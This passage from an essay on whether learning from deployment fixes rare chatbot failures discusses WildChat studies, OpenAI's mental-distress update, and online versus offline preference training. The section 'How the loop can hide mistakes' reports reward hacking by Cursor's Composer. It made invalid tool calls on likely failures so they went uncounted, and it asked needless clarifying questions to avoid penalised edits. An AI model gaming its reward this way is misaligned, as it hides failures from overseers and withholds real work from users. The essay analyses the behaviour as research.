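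Kleine Buening and colleagues' method, which compares a model's word probabilities with and without the user's follow-up, also depended on how conversations were selected. Their 14,000 conversations came from a subset of WildChat in which users had given feedback. With the same number chosen at random, the gain on AlpacaEval 2.0 shrank from 2.6 points to 1.4, and the score on hard technical prompts fell by 0.6 points instead of rising by 1.5. In a separate test with simulated users, the model learned three compatible preferences one after another without losing the earlier ones. This is encouraging for lasting fixes, although each preference applied to hundreds of consecutive interactions.

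Neither WildChat study reports results separately for rare requests, and averages can hide large losses. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), for example, reports training a 13-billion-parameter model on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where volunteers compare chatbots' answers. The model's instruction-following score rose from 44 to 51, but its safety score fell from 92 to 67.

### Rare failures that did become less common

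Meta's repeated red-teaming of Llama 2 shows that training can correct failures once someone has found them. On average, each new candidate model handled 90% of the prompts that had produced violations in the previous round. Finding a new failure in the 7-billion-parameter model also went from taking a tester about 33 minutes to more than two hours. But the prompts came from employees, contractors and outside vendors, not from users.

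The best public evidence from a deployed product is OpenAI's work on users in mental distress. On 3 October 2025, OpenAI updated the default version of GPT-5 to respond better to signs of psychosis or mania, suicidal thinking and emotional reliance on the chatbot. OpenAI estimates these results:

| Conversations involving | Share of messages | Fall in failures in live use | Compliant on hard tests, before and after | Fewer bad replies than GPT-4o, per clinicians |
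|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.01% | 65% | 27% → 92% | 39% |
| Suicide or self-harm | 0.05% | 65% | 77% → 91% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | 0.03% | about 80% | 50% → 97% | 42% |

More than 170 clinicians contributed by writing ideal responses, rating the model's responses or advising OpenAI. OpenAI also wrote detailed guides to good and bad behaviour, which it used in training and measurement. OpenAI mentions real conversations as a way to find and measure the risks, but doesn't say it trained on them. The work therefore shows that a developer can use deployment to find out what to fix and whether the fix worked, but not that users' prompts were better training material than prompts the clinicians might have written.

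Automated graders scored the hard tests, while clinicians compared more than 1,800 responses from the new model and earlier ones. The clinicians' figures depend least on OpenAI's graders, but they compare the new model with GPT-4o, not with the version it replaced. The scores on the hard tests probably exaggerate the improvement, because OpenAI built the tests around cases its existing models handled badly (*Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, 2025). If some of those bad replies were due to chance, even the old model would have done better on a second try.

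The figures from live use avoid that bias, though they depend on detecting rare conversations accurately. OpenAI's 65% fall for self-harm also reflects other safeguards introduced alongside the new model. Even with some detection error, a fall of this size is strong evidence that developers can reduce failures on uncommon prompts.

Other abilities changed little. The score for avoiding extremist content fell from 0.933 to 0.925, though most other safety scores rose. Accuracy on a set of short factual questions fell from 46% to 44%. OpenAI's published tests show no sharp drop like the one on XSTest.

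These failures are still far more common than the one-in-a-million failures considered earlier. If the old model handled a fifth of the messages about psychosis or mania badly, the failure occurred in one of every 50,000 messages, and a 65% fall would reduce that to about one in 143,000. The problem had also attracted public attention, and OpenAI could assemble scores of specialists to work on it, which a company can't do for thousands of obscure failures. Even then, the update came more than six months after emails about users' delusions had reached OpenAI's leaders in March 2025.

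Training alone may not correct some rare failures. Like the person asking about painkillers, users who might harm themselves or others are hard to identify from a single message, so the model needs context from earlier messages as well as better training. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes short notes on earlier warning signs, which ChatGPT can consult when a later request might be dangerous. In tests across several conversations, safe responses increased by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. Users had no meaningful preference between ordinary replies written with the notes and those written without them. But OpenAI designed the test conversations, and the results don't show how much harm the notes prevent in deployment.

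### New responses or new prompts?

Online training often beats training on a fixed dataset, but this offers limited support for learning from deployment because the best-known comparisons used new responses without new prompts. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) trained models at Google DeepMind on four public datasets. The online and offline models used the same prompts and the same original human comparisons. The online models learned from their own new responses, which a preference model judged, while the offline models learned from the stored responses.

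Tang and colleagues found that online training gave better results than training on stored responses for the same amount of drift from the starting model, and higher peak performance on all four datasets. They tested whether greater variety in the new responses explained this advantage, and found that it didn't convincingly do so. Making the stored responses more like the starting model's own did help. The benefit therefore seems to come from correcting what the model currently tends to do, so it isn't evidence that new prompts would help.

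Later findings are mostly similar. In *CroCo* (2026), a model that learned from another model's responses gained at most 1.7 points and often nothing, far less than when it learned from its own. *SIMPLEMIX* (2025) found that a model's own responses helped mainly on tasks with objectively right answers, such as mathematics, and made little difference on open-ended tasks. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that a reward model fitted only to the first policy's responses can mislead later policies, even if the supply of those responses is unlimited.

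New responses from the model can't help much if it almost never produces a good one. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) describes online preference training as reshaping what a model already does, within the limits of what it produces. Suppose a model answers a rare request well once in 1,000 tries. If it generates 64 responses, as in one of Jin and colleagues' methods, the chance that any of them is good is only 6%. If none is, training can only reward the least bad answer, so someone has to write a good one, as clinicians did for OpenAI.

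*Unpacking DPO and PPO* includes one of the few tests of new prompts. For each of several already trained reward models, the researchers changed only the prompts used to train the policy. With a 70-billion-parameter reward model, training on 20,000 school mathematics problems raised accuracy on a mathematics test from 46% to as much as 62%. The best result with 60,000 general prompts was 58%. But a weaker reward model, trained only on general prompts, gave worse results when the policy was trained on any other prompts. Adding mathematics and coding prompts to the general set also slightly lowered the average score across all tests with each of four reward models.

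Prompts from deployment are likely to work the same way. They can help with the cases they cover if the judge is reliable on those cases. The general average may not improve, so it is a poor measure of whether the new prompts were worth collecting.

### How the loop can hide mistakes

Cursor has described two ways Composer learned to avoid bad rewards without doing better work. One involved tool calls, the fixed-format requests Composer makes to read a file or run a command. At first Cursor discarded training examples with invalid calls. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, so those failures never counted against it. Cursor fixed this by treating invalid calls as bad examples.

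In the other case, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because part of its reward depended on the edits it made and it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Some of these questions were worth asking, but the reward never discouraged asking too many, and the share of replies with edits fell sharply. Cursor noticed this in its monitoring and changed the reward.

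Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are easier to catch with real users than in a simulation. A simulated test gives a cheating model a higher score, whereas people trying to get work done will object, so each attempted hack "essentially becomes a bug report". This is a fair point about common tricks that annoy people. But monitoring the editing rate is what revealed the needless questions, and that rate would hardly move if a trick appeared in only one of every 100,000 tasks. Users also can't report a trick they don't notice, such as skipping a check they assume the agent has run.

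The broken calls are particularly worrying for rare failures because they removed the hardest tasks from the data. Data can also go missing without a faulty filter. Casper and colleagues warn that when a developer trains the reward model on the current policy's responses, behaviours with overestimated rewards become more common in the feedback, while those with underestimated rewards disappear. Judges can soon correct the overestimates, but the underestimates persist because judges no longer see those behaviours.

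For example, suppose a user asks about "my tablets" and the best reply is to ask which tablets they mean. The supervised model asks in 10% of its replies to such requests, but the reward model scores the question one point too low. The policy that maximises the RLHF objective makes each response's probability proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

With $\beta = 0.2$, a one-point error divides the odds of asking by $e^5$, or about 148. If 10% of replies would have asked the question under the correct scores, only about one in 1,300 now does. At 500 such requests a day, that is a drop from 50 replies a day to about one every three days. Even if someone reviews all 500, the feedback contains hardly any examples that could help correct the reward model's error.

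This is a form of auto-induced distributional shift, a term from *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) for changes that an algorithm's own behaviour causes in its data. In the paper's example, a content recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can raise its score by changing its mix of users instead of by predicting better. A chatbot can similarly change its own data by driving away people with unusual requests, as in the Faroese example.

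*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) offers a more optimistic theory, in which, with a large enough batch of new responses, each update brings the policy closer to the target and makes the next batch more informative, even without deliberate exploration. But a batch large enough for common requests may contain no examples of a rare request. Developers can reduce this problem by continuing to sample some responses from older models or by asking people to write alternatives. Casper and colleagues consider the problem tractable, though they note it becomes difficult once the policy stops producing varied answers.

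### The experiment that is missing

None of these studies directly compares deployment prompts with carefully chosen ones on rare cases. A company could make this comparison by training two copies of the same model, each with the same labelling budget, say 50,000 expert judgements. It would train one copy on prompts from its users, found with whatever search methods it considers best, and the other on prompts from contractors, specialists, red-teamers and language models. It would generate fresh responses from both copies, use the same judges for both and give rare cases the same weight.

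The budget has to include the work of searching the logs. In the earlier example with two AI judges, 86 of every 1,000 flagged conversations contained the failure, so experts who checked 50,000 would confirm about 4,300 cases. With one judge and a 1% false-alarm rate, they would confirm only about 50. Training a third copy of the model on randomly chosen user prompts would show how much of any benefit came from the search.

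Choosing a fair test is the hardest part. Rare cases from later traffic would favour the model trained on user prompts, while cases from red-teamers would favour the other. The company should use both and report the results separately. It should also keep the people who write prompts for the second copy away from the logs and from staff who have read them. Otherwise they will write prompts about problems that deployment has already revealed, as OpenAI's clinicians may have done.

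The test would need many kinds of rare request. An 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 20% to 10% requires about 200 cases per model. If those were 200 versions of one request, the result would show only whether the model had learned that request. Two hundred different kinds of request would be much more informative. Each should have several wordings, because small changes in wording can greatly alter how often a model fails. Experts should grade the answers without knowing which model wrote them. The company would also have to test ordinary and borderline prompts, because a model that refused everything unusual might do well on the dangerous cases.

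Outside researchers could try a smaller version with WildChat by comparing a model trained on its prompts with one trained on an equal number written by specialists. WildChat's conversations are old and mostly short, so the result might not apply to agents. In either version, the researchers should check which kinds of test request also appeared in the training logs. If the model trained on user prompts did better only on those kinds, the benefit would depend on the logs covering them, and the kinds still missing would remain a problem.
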